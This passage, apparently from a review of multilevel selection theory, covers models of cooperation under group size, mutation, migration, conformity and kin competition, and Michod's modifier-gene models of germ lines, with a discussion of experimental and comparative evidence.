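Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had earlier proposed that linkage has another benefit when protocells contain few genes. It makes a dividing protocell less likely to leave one daughter, by chance, without any copy of a gene it needs. They found that linked pairs could spread even if they copied themselves at only half the speed of single genes. In earlier models of this kind, unlinked genes coexisted best at intermediate numbers per protocell, because very small groups lost genes by accident and in very large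 groups the faster-copying gene outcompeted the others.

### Group size and mutation

Mutation also makes groups less uniform. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, studied how mutation rate and group size together determine whether cooperation rises or falls. They simulated 500,000 replicators, which could stand for molecules in protocells or cells in bodies. Each had a heritable level of altruism that lowered its own reproduction but raised that of its group. When a group grew beyond n members, it divided at random. Mutations were as likely to raise altruism as to lower it, and replicators did not migrate between groups.

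The team ran the simulation with many combinations of n and the mutation rate μ and recorded whether average altruism increased or decreased. Larger groups and higher mutation rates both favoured cheating. Along the boundary between increase and decrease, n and μ followed the rule

n μ^α = constant.

In the team's earlier protocell models, the exponent α was about one half. To keep the balance, the mutation rate then has to fall to a quarter of its value if groups double in size, and to a hundredth if they become ten times as large. The rule also held when selection within groups was ten times stronger or ten times weaker than selection between them.

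The exponent α depends on how strong selection is and how the trait varies, so a biologist would need to know both to apply the rule to real cells. When altruism could take any value, α fell towards zero as selection became weaker, so the mutation rate stopped mattering. The team's equations suggest that this happens because, without selection, mutation increases the variation within and between groups in the same proportion, and the balance depends only on the ratio of the two. In a second model, in which each replicator was either an altruist or a cheat, α rose towards one. The result also applies only to the short term, because the model lets altruism rise or fall without limit.

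A mediator that lowers the mutation rate may thus have the same effect as reducing group size. How much it helps depends on α, and it hardly helps when α is close to zero.

### Contests between groups and punishment within them

In Cooney's first model, a group's reproduction depends only on its own make-up. Human groups may instead compete in direct contests, where the result also depends on the opponent. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, modeled contests between pairs of groups in which the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. They proved that defectors take over if such contests are rare enough. For more frequent contests, they conjectured a threshold that agrees well with their simulations. It has the same form as λ*, except that the denominator is an all-cooperator group's chance of beating an all-defector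 group minus its chance of losing to one. The shadow also appears to persist in this model.

They also proved that any amount of competition between groups eventually produces full cooperation if three conditions hold: a few defectors cannot invade a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, all-cooperator groups do best in contests, and some groups start with enough cooperators. This is true even if defectors win in groups with fewer cooperators. A mediator therefore only needs to make defection unprofitable in groups where cooperators are already common.

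In Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, the mediator is punishment. Cooperators can pay to penalise defectors, following an earlier simulation by Robert Boyd and colleagues. If the group with more punishers is more likely to win a contest, the threshold is

λ* = θ × (cost of cooperating + fixed cost of punishing − penalty for defecting).

Without punishment, the threshold is θ times the cost of cooperating. Punishment lowers it only if the penalty exceeds the fixed cost that punishers bear even when nobody defects. A cost they bear only when they meet a defector does not affect the threshold, because a group made up almost entirely of punishers has hardly any defectors.

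If groups win contests by having a higher average payoff, a penalty can either lower or raise the threshold. With a benefit of 2, a cost of cooperating of 1 and a fixed cost of punishing of 0.86, Cooney's formula gives a threshold of 1.86θ when there is no penalty. A penalty of 0.14 lowers it to 1.72θ, but a penalty of 0.75 raises it to 2.09θ. Only a penalty above 1.86 makes a group of punishers safe from defectors and removes the threshold.

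Moderate punishment can backfire in this way because a group with few punishers loses payoff to punishing and to penalties but gains little cooperation. Part of the effect comes from how Cooney models contests between groups. A group's chance of winning depends on its payoff lead divided by the largest possible payoff gap between two groups. Harsher penalties can widen that gap by lowering the payoff of the worst groups, so the same lead gives a smaller advantage. When groups reproduce according to their payoffs, without contests, stronger punishment never raises the threshold.

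### How groups reproduce

The shadow of lower-level selection depends on exact copying and infinitely large groups. In earlier work on protocells, Fontanari and Serva included random changes in a protocell's make-up and migration between protocells, and found conditions in which two equally necessary genes could coexist without being linked. In *Beneficial laggards*, Boza and Számadó also found that simulated groups could settle into stable mixtures of cooperators and free riders. In their game, a common project produces a benefit once enough members contribute, and free riders can help the group avoid wasted effort.

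Whether cooperation survives also depends on which group a new one replaces. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) placed 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals in a ring. Each group could help its two neighbours but lowered its own payoff by doing so, which put cooperation at a disadvantage between groups as well as within them. When groups with high payoffs were more likely to split and one half replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared, even without selection inside groups. The most successful groups tended to have cooperative neighbours, so their offspring mostly replaced other cooperators.

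Cooperation could survive when the new group instead replaced the worse-off of the two neighbours, or when a random group died and the better-off neighbour split to fill the gap. The choice between neighbours had to depend on payoff, but the first group could be chosen at random.

When Ispolatov and colleagues made group division more random, the two halves differed more and the population usually reached a higher level of cooperation. But when new groups replaced random neighbours, cooperators did not persist, however random the division was.

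Random division can also give one half of a group a larger share of cooperators than the whole group had, which exact copying cannot do. In the journal version of *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney leave open whether the shadow would persist if groups split in this way.

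## How migration and mixing make groups alike

In the basic models of the last section, nobody leaves the group they were born in. Real groups exchange members, which makes them more alike. Take the two groups from the Price equation example, with 80 and 20 per cent cooperators, but suppose that each has thousands of members and that one member in ten moves to the other group every generation. The shares become 74 and 26 per cent after one generation, 69 and 31 after two, and 65 and 35 after three. F, the share of variation that lies between groups, drops from 0.36 to 0.23, then to 0.15 and 0.09. Cooperation needed an F above 0.20 in that example, so by the second generation the overall share of cooperators would be falling. By the third, F would be too low even with the fine on defectors, which lowered the requirement to 0.10.

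Chance, by contrast, makes groups differ, because some members of a group leave more offspring than others by luck. The mix of types in each group therefore drifts separately, and it drifts fastest in small groups.

### Wright's island model

In 1931 the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out where migration and drift balance. His island model has an unlimited number of groups, each with n members. In every generation, a fraction d of each group's members are newcomers drawn at random from the other groups. Members are diploid, with two copies of each gene, so a group holds 2n copies.

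In this model, F is the probability that two gene copies from the same group descend from a single copy in that group, with no migrant on either line of descent. F can be derived in three steps.

1. The two copies can share such an ancestor only if neither has just arrived, which has probability (1 − d)².
2. If both are local, they come from the same copy in the parents' generation with probability 1/(2n).
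3. Otherwise they come from two different copies in that generation, which share an ancestor with probability F.

At the balance point F no longer changes, so

F = (1 − d)² [1/(2n) + (1 − 1/(2n)) F].

Solving for F gives (1 − d)² / [2n − (2n − 1)(1 − d)²]. When d is small, this is close to

F ≈ 1/(1 + 4nd).

The product nd is the number of migrants that a group receives per generation. Group size matters only through this product, because a larger group drifts more slowly but each migrant also changes it less. Mutation makes gene copies differ much as migration does, and *An allele-sharing, moment-based estimator of global, population-specific and population-pair FST* gives a version of the formula in which the mutation rate μ is added to d.

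Haploid organisms carry one copy of each gene, so n replaces 2n and F is about 1/(1 + 2nd). *Kin selection favors religious traditions* (2023) uses this one-parent formula for women who trace their descent through their mothers. The formula also fits the two-group example, where each offspring has the same type as its only parent.

| Migrants per generation | F, diploid | F, haploid | Haploid cooperators gain without the fine? | With the fine? |
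|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | no | no |

With diploid inheritance, one migrant per generation would put F at the 0.20 threshold. The haploid population can absorb just under 2 migrants per generation without the fine and just under 4.5 with it, so a mediator can offset a good deal of migration.

The approximation assumes that migrants are a small part of the group. In groups of ten, ten migrants would replace everyone, yet a member's relatedness to its whole group would still be 0.1.

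Few natural populations meet Wright's other assumptions. In *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, Whitlock and McCauley (1999) conclude that F is an excellent measure of how much groups differ but rarely a reliable guide to how many migrants they exchange. For example, the same number of migrants produces a higher F if they go mostly to neighbouring groups. F can also take a long time to reach a new balance. By their formula, diploid groups of 1,000 that receive one migrant per generation need about 280 generations to get halfway there, while groups of ten need about three. To find out whether cooperation can survive in a real population, it is therefore better to measure F directly than to infer it from counts of migrants.

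### Migration between groups that split

Traulsen and Nowak also added migration to their model of groups that grow and split. With many large groups and rare migration, selection favours cooperation if

B/C > 1 + x + n/m,

where x is the average number of migrants that a group sends out during its lifetime. (As before, m is the number of groups.) With 100 groups of 100, the benefit has to be more than 2 times the cost without migration, 3 times with one migrant per lifetime, and 7 times with five.

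The extra term comes from additional takeovers by migrants. Groups in this model nearly always consist of one type, so a migrant matters only if it is a defector among cooperators or a cooperator among defectors. Each has roughly a 1/n chance of taking over its new group, but the defector's chance is slightly higher. The defector's relative advantage is proportional to nC, so the difference between the two chances is proportional to C. Each migrant per lifetime therefore subtracts about C from cooperative groups' advantage of B − C when groups split. With an unlimited number of groups, the condition becomes B − C > xC. This has the same form as the rule from the Price equation, with 1/x in place of F/(1 − F), which is 1/(2nd) in the haploid island model.

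The resemblance is no accident. *Group selection and kin selection*, a reply to Traulsen and Nowak, derives all their results from kin selection theory.

Migration does not always hurt cooperators. Pichugin (2015) points out that defectors are better at taking over the groups they enter, but productive groups of cooperators send out more migrants, which can favour cooperation when migration is rare. In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013) object that the view of migration as harmful to altruism rests on models in which individuals interact in pairs or benefits increase linearly with the number of helpers. They find that altruism can spread more easily when it is contingent on what others in the group do. An altruist that stops helping when too few others join in loses little in most groups and gains a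 lot in the few that happen to contain many altruists.

### When relatives compete with each other

In 1992 Peter Taylor showed that limiting movement between groups may not help cooperation at all, even though it keeps groups different. In his island model, each group has room for exactly n breeders, however many young it raises. Limited movement surrounds a helper with relatives, but these relatives then compete with one another for the same few breeding places.

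Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, rederive the result for organisms with a single parent. The young in each group can help one another survive. Helping costs the helper C and gives its group B. Each young survivor then leaves for a random group with probability d, and n of the young in each group become breeders by lot. If leaving is safe, selection favours helping when

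rB − C > (1 − d)² r(B − C).

The left side is Hamilton's rule, and the right side is the loss from crowding. Helping adds B − C survivors to the group. An extra survivor stays with probability 1 − d, and if it stays, a fraction 1 − d of its rivals also grew up in the group. So with probability (1 − d)² it takes a place that another local would have had.

With ten breeders per group and a tenth of the young leaving, relatedness r is 0.37. Without crowding, helping would spread under Hamilton's rule if the benefit were more than 2.7 times the cost. With crowding, the benefit must be more than 10 times the cost, the same threshold as when all the young leave. Staying home raises both relatedness and crowding, and these effects cancel exactly, so the condition is B/C > n at every rate of dispersal. When the young mix completely, 1/n is the chance that two of them in the same group have the same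 mother. Helping therefore spreads only if the helper's own brood gains more than the helper loses.

Taylor's result limits what we can infer from a high F. The "yes" entries in the table, like the two-group example, assume that a more productive group contributes more to the next generation. Groups in Traulsen and Nowak's model can do this because a group that splits replaces a group anywhere in the population, so its extra members don't have to displace their relatives.

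The cancellation also depends on the young leaving with a fixed probability. Kanwal and Gardner let them respond to crowding, and found that selection then favours a rule under which every group keeps the same number of young and the surplus leaves. Extra survivors from helping no longer displace relatives. With ten breeders per group, if a fifth of those that leave die on the way, 22 per cent leave and the benefit has to be 4.7 times the cost for helping to evolve. If half of them die, only 10 per cent leave and 2.7 times is enough. Under this rule, altruism is greater where fewer young leave, and their simulations of 50,000 breeders showed the same pattern.

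### Moving together and starting small

Relatives can also avoid the trap by leaving together, which biologists call budding. Gardner and West explain in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding* that this relaxes local competition without reducing kinship. Ten migrants that leave one group together and settle an empty site are still related to each other, unlike ten that arrive from different groups, and their departure leaves more room for the relatives that stayed.

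The way a group divides also affects how much the new groups differ. If ten haploid members, five of them cooperators, split at random into two groups of five, F between the halves averages 0.11. For a group of 100 it averages only 0.01, since large random samples resemble each other. But if a group consists of a cooperative family and a selfish one, and it splits along family lines, F is 1. Troops of rhesus macaques often split in roughly this way, with maternal relatives leaving together.

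Groups with few founders can differ greatly however much cells move between groups. Suppose that all the haploid cells in a population leave their groups and mix, and random cells start the new groups. F among the new groups is 1 divided by the number of founders, so it is 1 with a single founder, 0.5 with two and 0.1 with ten. In the two-group example, cooperators would gain with up to four founders, or up to nine with the fine. Whitlock and McCauley note that F usually rises for the same reason when local populations keep dying out and a few colonists replace them.

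*Microbial Primer* (2024) describes evidence that this matters in nature. Species whose groups grow from one cell are more likely to have sterile helper cells than species whose groups form when cells gather from different places. The comparison covers many species, which may also differ in other ways.

### Mixing bacterial lineages in the laboratory

A single founder does not protect a group if the founder's lineage must first compete in a mixed population. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still vial of broth, sticky mutants form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Non-sticky mutants then arise inside the mat. They do not strengthen it and can eventually sink it, but they can also swim away, and some of their descendants mutate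 back to the sticky type and build new mats.

The team turned this cycle into a form of group reproduction. One sticky cell founded each mat, which grew for six days. The researchers then moved its non-sticky cells to a fresh vial for three days and picked one colony of the most common new sticky type to found the next mat. A mat that collapsed or failed to produce either cell type died out, and a randomly chosen surviving group took its place.

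Each treatment had 15 replicate populations of eight mats and ran for ten such generations. In the first treatment, the team kept the non-sticky cells from each mat separate. In the second, they pooled the cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the pool to start all eight vials of the next phase. They then compared one evolved clone from each replicate with 15 ancestral lines.

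| | Kept separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring mats, in competition with a marked ancestor | increased | no significant change |
| Number of cells in the mat | decreased | increased |
| Rate of switching between cell types | increased sharply | increased slightly |

Rose and colleagues describe the result in the separate lineages as fitness decoupling, though biologists disagree about how cell numbers relate to the fitness of cells. The cause seems to be a trade-off, since ancestral lines that switched more readily between the two cell types had less dense mats. Switching keeps the cycle going, so it determines which mats have offspring. When the cells mixed, however, a lineage also had to outnumber its rivals in every vial, which favoured dense growth. The team's computer model, run 600 times per treatment, produced the same contrast between the separate and mixed treatments when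 it included the trade-off.

Pooling probably also made the groups alike. A mat whose non-sticky cells appeared early could supply most of the pooled cells, and its descendants would dominate all eight vials. The new mats in each pooled population looked identical, but the team did not measure their genetic variation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from lost variation and how much from stronger competition among cells. If one lineage fills every vial, selection between groups has almost no variation to act on, even when each mat is founded by a single cell.

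The researchers were modelling a pond in which each reed holds a separate mat. According to an account of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity* research, the spacing of the reeds keeps the mats distinct. Rose and colleagues suggest that scarce nutrients could have a similar effect by keeping swimming cells sparse. They also note that an animal can keep its young inside its body until they are many-celled, so that they never compete as loose cells. Many plants and marine animals do release pollen, sperm or eggs that compete fiercely, but the team thinks this probably evolved later, in organisms that were already well integrated.

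### Imitation and conformity

Learned traits can spread between groups without migration. A villager who copies a habit from the next village changes the local share of that habit just as a migrant who brought it would. For such traits, d is the fraction of people in each generation who get the trait from outside, whether they copied it or brought it with them when they moved. Trade and gossip can therefore make villages culturally alike even when few people marry out.

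But learning can also undo the effect of migration. In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled conformity, a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose the two large groups at the start of this section are villages, and a tenth of their people still change places each generation. After the first exchange, 74 per cent of the first village cooperate. If each young person copies one random villager, the share stays at 74 per cent. If each copies the majority of three random villagers, it rises to 83 per cent.

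When this continues, and nothing else favours either behaviour, the villages settle at about 94 and 6 per cent cooperators. F is then 0.78, even though a tenth of the people still move every generation. Without conformity, F would fall below 0.01 within ten generations. The newcomers' children learn local habits, so migration mixes the villagers' genes but hardly their behaviour. This may help explain why neighbouring human groups tend to differ more in culture than in genes.

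In this example, conformity maintains a stable difference between the villages only if fewer than one person in eight moves per generation. With more movement, a small disturbance is enough to tip both villages towards the same behaviour. Conformity also favours whichever behaviour is already common. In the second village it reduces the share of cooperators from 20 per cent to 6, and almost nobody will copy a lone cooperator who moves there.

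## Modifier genes that reduce conflict inside a group of cells

A group that starts from a single cell and takes in no migrants still becomes genetically mixed, because cells mutate as they divide. A mutant that appears early in the growth of a large body has dozens of divisions to outgrow its neighbours. In the 1990s Michod and Roze modelled genes that change how a group of cells develops, and worked out when such a gene can spread by limiting the damage from mutants.

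Their model follows two genes. The first has two versions, or alleles: C, which makes a cell cooperate, and D, which makes it defect. The second, the modifier, has an allele m that leaves development unchanged and an allele M that changes it, for example by setting up a germ line, a separate lineage of cells that produces the founders of new groups. Cells are haploid, so each carries one allele of each gene.

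### One generation of the model

Michod (1997), in *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Individuality*, set out how a group develops before any modifier appears.

1. A single cell founds each group and divides for a time t. Cooperators divide once per unit of time, so without mutation a cooperating founder would have 2^t descendants.
2. At each division, a cooperator turns into a defector with probability μ. Defectors never turn back.
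3. Defectors divide b times as fast as cooperators.
4. The full-grown group has k cells, and a share f of them cooperate. It produces new founders in proportion to k(1 + βf), where β is the benefit of cooperation to the group.
5. The new founders are a random sample of the group's cells, so a share f of them cooperate.

Michod and Roze's main example has μ = 0.003, β = 30, t = 40 and b = 1.1. Forty divisions produce about a trillion cells. If the founder cooperates, the group grows to 1.6 trillion cells, and 59 per cent of them still cooperate. Mutation alone would have left 89 per cent, because the probability that a lineage goes through 40 divisions without mutating is 0.997^40, or 0.89. The rest of the loss occurs because defectors divide faster.

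If the founder is a defector, the group has no cooperators but grows to 17.6 trillion cells. The cooperator's group still produces 1.756 times as many founders, because β is so large. Only 59 per cent of these founders cooperate, so the group produces 1.043 cooperating founders for every founder from a defector's group. Rare cooperators therefore multiply just 4 per cent faster than defectors.

As cooperators become more common, the average output of groups rises, and cooperators stop increasing in frequency when this average also reaches 1.043. If q is the share of cooperators among founders, this happens when 1.756q + (1 − q) = 1.043, which gives q = 0.057, so only about 6 per cent of founders cooperate without a modifier.

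### Four equilibria

With both genes, the population can come to rest in four states.

| | Without the modifier (m) | With the modifier (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors only | 1. Single cells, no real group | 2. Never stable |
| Cooperators and defectors | 3. Cooperating groups | 4. Groups that limit their own conflict |

Mutation keeps producing defectors, so no state has only cooperators. The population ends up in state 1 when the advantage of defecting is too large for cooperators to survive. State 2 is unstable because a modifier usually reduces fitness somewhat, and a population of defectors has no cooperation for it to protect. Michod calls the groups in state 3 proto-organisms and those in state 4 individual organisms. In this model, the transition in individuality is the step from state 3 to state 4.

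### A shorter path to the next generation

In the published example, M creates a germ line that divides 35 fewer times than the rest of the body, or soma. The soma still goes through 40 divisions and fills up with defectors as before. But the founders of the next groups come from a lineage that has divided only five times, which stays unmutated with probability 0.997^5, or 0.985. Defectors have little time to multiply in it, so 98 per cent of a cooperating group's founders cooperate.

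| | No germ line | Germ line with 5 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lineage stays unmutated | 0.89 | 0.985 |
| Cooperators among a cooperating group's new founders | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Cooperators among all founders, at equilibrium | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Benefit β that cooperation needs to survive | 28.7 | 16.7 |

These figures agree with the published graphs, in which cooperation rises from nearly zero to more than 0.90 and the heritability of group fitness rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Heritability here is the slope from regressing offspring groups' fitness on their parent groups' fitness. Defectors' groups produce only defectors, so the slope equals the share of cooperators among a cooperating group's new founders, which is 0.59 without the germ line and 0.98 with it.

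A population's response to selection is the strength of selection multiplied by heritability. *Trait heritability in major transitions* (2018) points out that for group adaptations, the relevant heritability is that of the group's trait. *Wanted* (2026) takes up Lee Altenberg's older suggestion that modifier theory is the study of alleles that affect how faithfully organisms pass on their traits. The germ line modifier fits this description well because it makes new groups more closely resemble their parent groups.

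The rise from 6 to 96 per cent is so large partly because Michod and Roze chose a β of 30, barely above the minimum of 28.7 needed to maintain cooperation. With a β of 40, 28 per cent of founders would cooperate even without a germ line.

The mutation rate matters even more. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, more than 99 per cent of founders would cooperate without any modifier. In *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions*, Michod and Nedelcu explain that 0.003 is the rate for the whole genome of a modern microbe. They apply it to a single gene that stands for all of a cell's cooperative functions, though they also developed more realistic versions with many possible mutations. Michod and his colleagues concede that applying the genome-wide rate to one gene is "clearly a leap". It seems defensible if many genes can break cooperation, but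 it means the example illustrates a mechanism and doesn't estimate how much conflict early organisms faced.

Some real germ lines go through many cell divisions. Michod's 1997 paper cites an estimate that about 20 divisions separate a human egg from the fertilised egg that the mother grew from, while about 400 separate an average sperm from the fertilised egg that the father grew from. A human body needs at least 40 divisions to reach its size, so only the egg's lineage fits the model's assumption that the germ line divides fewer times than the rest of the body.

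### Why the modifier spreads

M spreads because it stays in the same cells as C. A founder with both alleles, CM, grows into a group whose new founders are nearly all CM. It produces 1.73 cooperating founders for every founder from a defector's group, while a Cm founder produces 1.04. The share of cooperators that carry M therefore grows by about 65 per cent per generation while M is rare. Among M carriers, 96 per cent cooperate, compared with 6 per cent of m carriers. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, because one allele spreads through its association with another that has higher fitness.

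This works only if C is the fitter allele, which it always is at equilibrium. Mutation constantly turns C into D, so C can keep its share only if its carriers leave more descendants. In the Price equation, selection between groups balances the losses within them before and after the transition, but exceeds those losses while M is spreading.

Sex weakens the association between M and C. In a haploid organism with sex, two founders fuse and exchange genes before new groups grow. A rare CM cell will usually fuse with a defector, because defectors are common in state 3, and M may end up with D. If the two genes lie on different chromosomes, the exchange separates M from C in nearly half of all cases, and M's advantage drops from 65 per cent to about 5 per cent per generation. The modifier still spreads, but much more slowly, and a moderate reduction in fitness is enough to stop it.

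### What a modifier can afford to cost

A germ line removes cells from the work of the body. In asexual organisms, the modifier spreads from state 3 if

output kept × new heritability > old heritability,

where the output kept is the output of a CM group as a fraction of that of a Cm group. (This is a simplified form of the condition that Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003) derive in the fourth part of *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*.) In the main example, a group could lose up to 40 per cent of its output and the germ line would still spread. With free recombination, the limit is about 5 per cent.

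How much output a group loses by setting aside a germ line depends on which cells one counts. If only the germ cells themselves are unavailable for other work, the loss is tiny, because five divisions produce just 32 cells. The best strategy is then to set aside a single cell at the first division and let it divide as little as possible. But that cell would otherwise have produced half the body. If the group has to do without all those body cells, it loses half its output, more than the 40 per cent it can lose if the modifier is to spread. Setting aside one of the first four cells would reduce output by only a quarter, and the modifier would spread. When Michod and colleagues counted the missing body cells, they found that separating the germ line at an intermediate stage worked best, because an early separation removes too many body cells and a late one allows too many mutants into the germ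 line.

A modifier can also fail to spread because there is too little conflict. At a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, heritability is already 0.998 without a germ line, so a germ line that reduced the group's output by more than about 0.2 per cent could not spread. A modifier can fail in small bodies for the same reason, since defectors there have few cell divisions in which to multiply.

Too much conflict also stops the modifier from spreading, because it removes the cooperators on which M depends. Suppose that β is 20 instead of 30. A population with a germ line would then have about 90 per cent cooperators, but a population without one loses cooperation altogether. If M arises after that, only defectors remain, and a DM group does slightly worse than a Dm group, so the germ line can't restore cooperation. A modifier of this kind therefore spreads only in an intermediate range, where conflict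 is harmful but has not yet eliminated the cooperators.

### Other ways to develop

Michod and his colleagues used the same two-gene method for several other modifiers. The table applies the formulas to the main example. For an unmodified group, the value in the last column would be 0.59.

| Modifier | What it changes | Example | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ line | divisions between founders | 5 instead of 40 | 0.98 |
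| Lower mutation rate | μ | a tenth as high | 0.94 |
| Policing | b, at a cost in β | defectors' advantage halved | 0.78 |
| Programmed cell death | division of defectors | defectors stop dividing | 0.99 |

In the policing model, cooperators spend time and energy monitoring other cells, which reduces the advantage of defecting but also lowers β, the benefit of cooperation to the group. In the main example, halving the defectors' advantage would be worthwhile even if it reduced β from 30 to 23. The policing cells are genetically almost identical to the cells they protect, so it matters little which of them spend the time and energy.

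Programmed cell death is a form of cell suicide that helps animals control the number of their cells and get rid of dangerous ones. In Michod and Nedelcu's model, the modifier makes mutant cells divide more slowly or die, but it also slightly reduces β. They used a smaller body than in the main example, with t = 20 and β = 3, and allowed some recombination. Their graphs show the modifier spreading when it reduces β by about 0.1, or some 3 per cent.

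As b rose towards about 1.07, the largest fitness loss at which the modifier could still spread dropped steeply, because cooperation was disappearing. Without cooperators, the modifier only made groups of defectors smaller. Surprisingly, the modifier could also spread if mutants divided more slowly than normal cells, although the fitness loss then had to be smaller. Such mutants harm themselves as well as the group, so they aren't selfish. A trait that now suppresses selfish cells may therefore have first evolved to remove defective ones. Germ line and policing modifiers behaved the same way.

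A fixed group size works differently, by removing the advantage of larger groups. In the basic model, defectors divide faster, so a defector's group grows more than ten times as large as a cooperator's, and larger groups produce more founders. Cooperation therefore has to compensate for this size advantage as well as for the losses inside the group. If output did not depend on size, and everything else stayed the same, the β needed for cooperation to survive would drop from 28.7 to about 1.2. Much of the "conflict" in the main example therefore comes from growth without a fixed limit. Michod considers such growth realistic for plants and for invertebrates that grow as clones, but less so for animals with a definite adult size.

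The main example includes founding each group from a single cell, but Michod's 1997 results show that this isn't always enough. If a defector founds a group, it has no cooperators to exploit and the group does badly, so selection can act against defectors. But the defectors' advantage compounds during growth, while the group benefits from cooperation only once, as an adult. Even without mutation, β has to exceed 2^((b − 1)t) − 1. With a b of 1.05, this threshold is 1 after 20 divisions, 1.8 after 30 and 3 after 40. For a β of 2, cooperation among haploid cells stayed high up to about a billion cells and then collapsed.

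Diploid organisms, which have two copies of each gene, could grow larger, because a cell with one defecting copy got only part of the advantage of defecting. But in those larger bodies, fewer than half of the gene copies were for cooperation. Michod took this as a reply to Maynard Smith's argument from relatedness. He noted that some plant cell lineages differ by 30 per cent in how fast they divide, well above the 10 per cent that was enough to threaten cooperation in his model. His reply depends on how often fast-dividing mutants also damage the organism, which the model takes as given.

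### Whether the model assumes what it explains

Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr objected that groups in the model can produce offspring groups from the start, although the origin of this ability is part of what needs explaining. Ellen Clarke warned of a similar circularity. Germ lines, single-cell founding and policing help to make a group an individual, so a theory of how groups become individuals cannot start with them already in place.

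Michod answers that M is absent in state 3. Groups there differ only because they start from different cells, and some produce more founders because they contain more cooperators. Groups reproduce more faithfully later, when the modifier is present. He grants that treating a whole germ line as the effect of one gene compresses many steps into one.

This answer seems right for the germ line but is incomplete. The main example also assumes a regular cycle in which groups grow from single cells and release single cells without mixing. In the experiments with bacterial mats, Rose and colleagues had to impose such a cycle themselves. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* (2023) also challenges the model, arguing that groups can acquire heritable traits without first evolving genes for the purpose. The two positions are compatible if simple groups start out with some heritability,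 as they do in state 3, and modifiers then increase it.

### The germ cells of *Volvox*

Michod and colleagues tested the germ line model on *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that has 16 germ cells and 2,000 to 4,000 body cells. The embryo sets the germ cells apart after nine divisions. The body cells divide two or three more times, then stop dividing and die within days.

The alga has the kind of mutant that the model assumes. Mutations in the gene *regA* let body cells grow, lose their flagella and turn into germ cells. The mutants arise fairly often in the laboratory, where they can do better than normal colonies because they don't need to swim. Nobody has found established populations of them in nature, presumably because their colonies sink.

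The way the alga makes its germ line fits the model less well. *Volvox* forms its 16 germ cells from 16 separate founder cells. It could in principle set aside one cell after the fifth division and let it divide four more times. Both routes would give 16 germ cells and 3,968 body cells, with nine divisions leading to each germ cell. According to the model, a germ line should evolve more easily from one founder. With 16 founders and a mutation rate of 0.003, the modifier spread only if defectors had an advantage of nearly 20 per cent, because there is little conflict to prevent in a colony this small.

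Michod and colleagues attribute the result to how the alga divides. A *Volvox* germ cell grows very large and then divides many times without growing in between, so its descendants get smaller with each division. Cells below about 8 thousandths of a millimetre become body cells. Sixteen germ cells from a single founder would probably end up too small, whereas unequal divisions can keep 16 separate lineages large enough. The explanation is plausible, but the team added it after the prediction had failed. It does show that inherited details of cell division can matter more than the best way to reduce conflict.

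They also think that this solution limited the alga's later evolution. Since the body cells cannot divide, the colony cannot grow after the embryo stage, repair itself or develop new tissues.

### Comparing living organisms

If conflict between cells limits how complex a body can become, organisms that reduce conflict should be more complex. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) tested this in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, using 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae whose cells can reproduce only as part of a group. They recorded whether each organism always starts from one cell and whether it separates its germ line early, then compared these traits with its numbers of cells and cell types. Their statistics accounted for the resemblance between related species.

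Organisms with an early germ line had more cell types for their size, but this pattern disappeared when animals were excluded. An early germ line was not associated with having more cells, and always starting from a single cell was not associated with more cells or more cell types. The two traits were correlated (0.74), so starting from a single cell might still have an indirect effect by making an early germ line easier to evolve.

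This supports the model less than the paper's title suggests. The model's most direct prediction is about size, because every extra division gives defectors more time, but the study found no link with size. Many trees are huge, yet they form their germ cells late, from the same stem cells that make leaves and wood.

The evidence on cell types also rests on few independent cases. In the team's reconstruction, an early germ line arose once in animals and once in the relatives of *Volvox*, and these algae did not become more complex afterwards. Wider surveys suggest that an early germ line arose several times in animals, but any other trait these animals share could also explain their many cell types.

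Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that some organisms thrive with neither a single-cell stage in every generation nor a separate germ line. The freshwater polyp *Hydra*, for instance, often reproduces by budding off a small but complete polyp, and its adult stem cells can produce both body cells and germ cells. It occasionally reproduces sexually and so passes through a single-cell stage, which simple models suggest may be enough to keep selfish cell lineages from persisting. In plants, growing each branch from a few cells has a similar effect because it separates mutants from other cells and makes whole branches compete.

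This conflict does occur in at least some of these organisms. Colonial sea squirts can fuse with their neighbours, and some cell lineages then produce only germ cells and contribute nothing to the joint colony's body. Conifers, which form their germ cells late, pass on more new mutations per generation than species with an early germ line, although this doesn't necessarily mean they pass on more selfish mutations.

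### Other reasons for a germ line

An early germ line could also evolve without conflict between cells. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (2016) models mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy and carry their own DNA. In this model, an early germ line spread when errors in copying this DNA were frequent, because germ cells divided fewer times and so accumulated fewer faulty copies. *Epigenetic inheritance systems contribute to the evolution of a germline* (2016) models the inheritance of chemical marks on genes, which cells can pass on but often erase when they specialise. If some marks are beneficial, cells that have lost them produce less successful offspring, and selection can favour mutations that prevent such cells from producing offspring.

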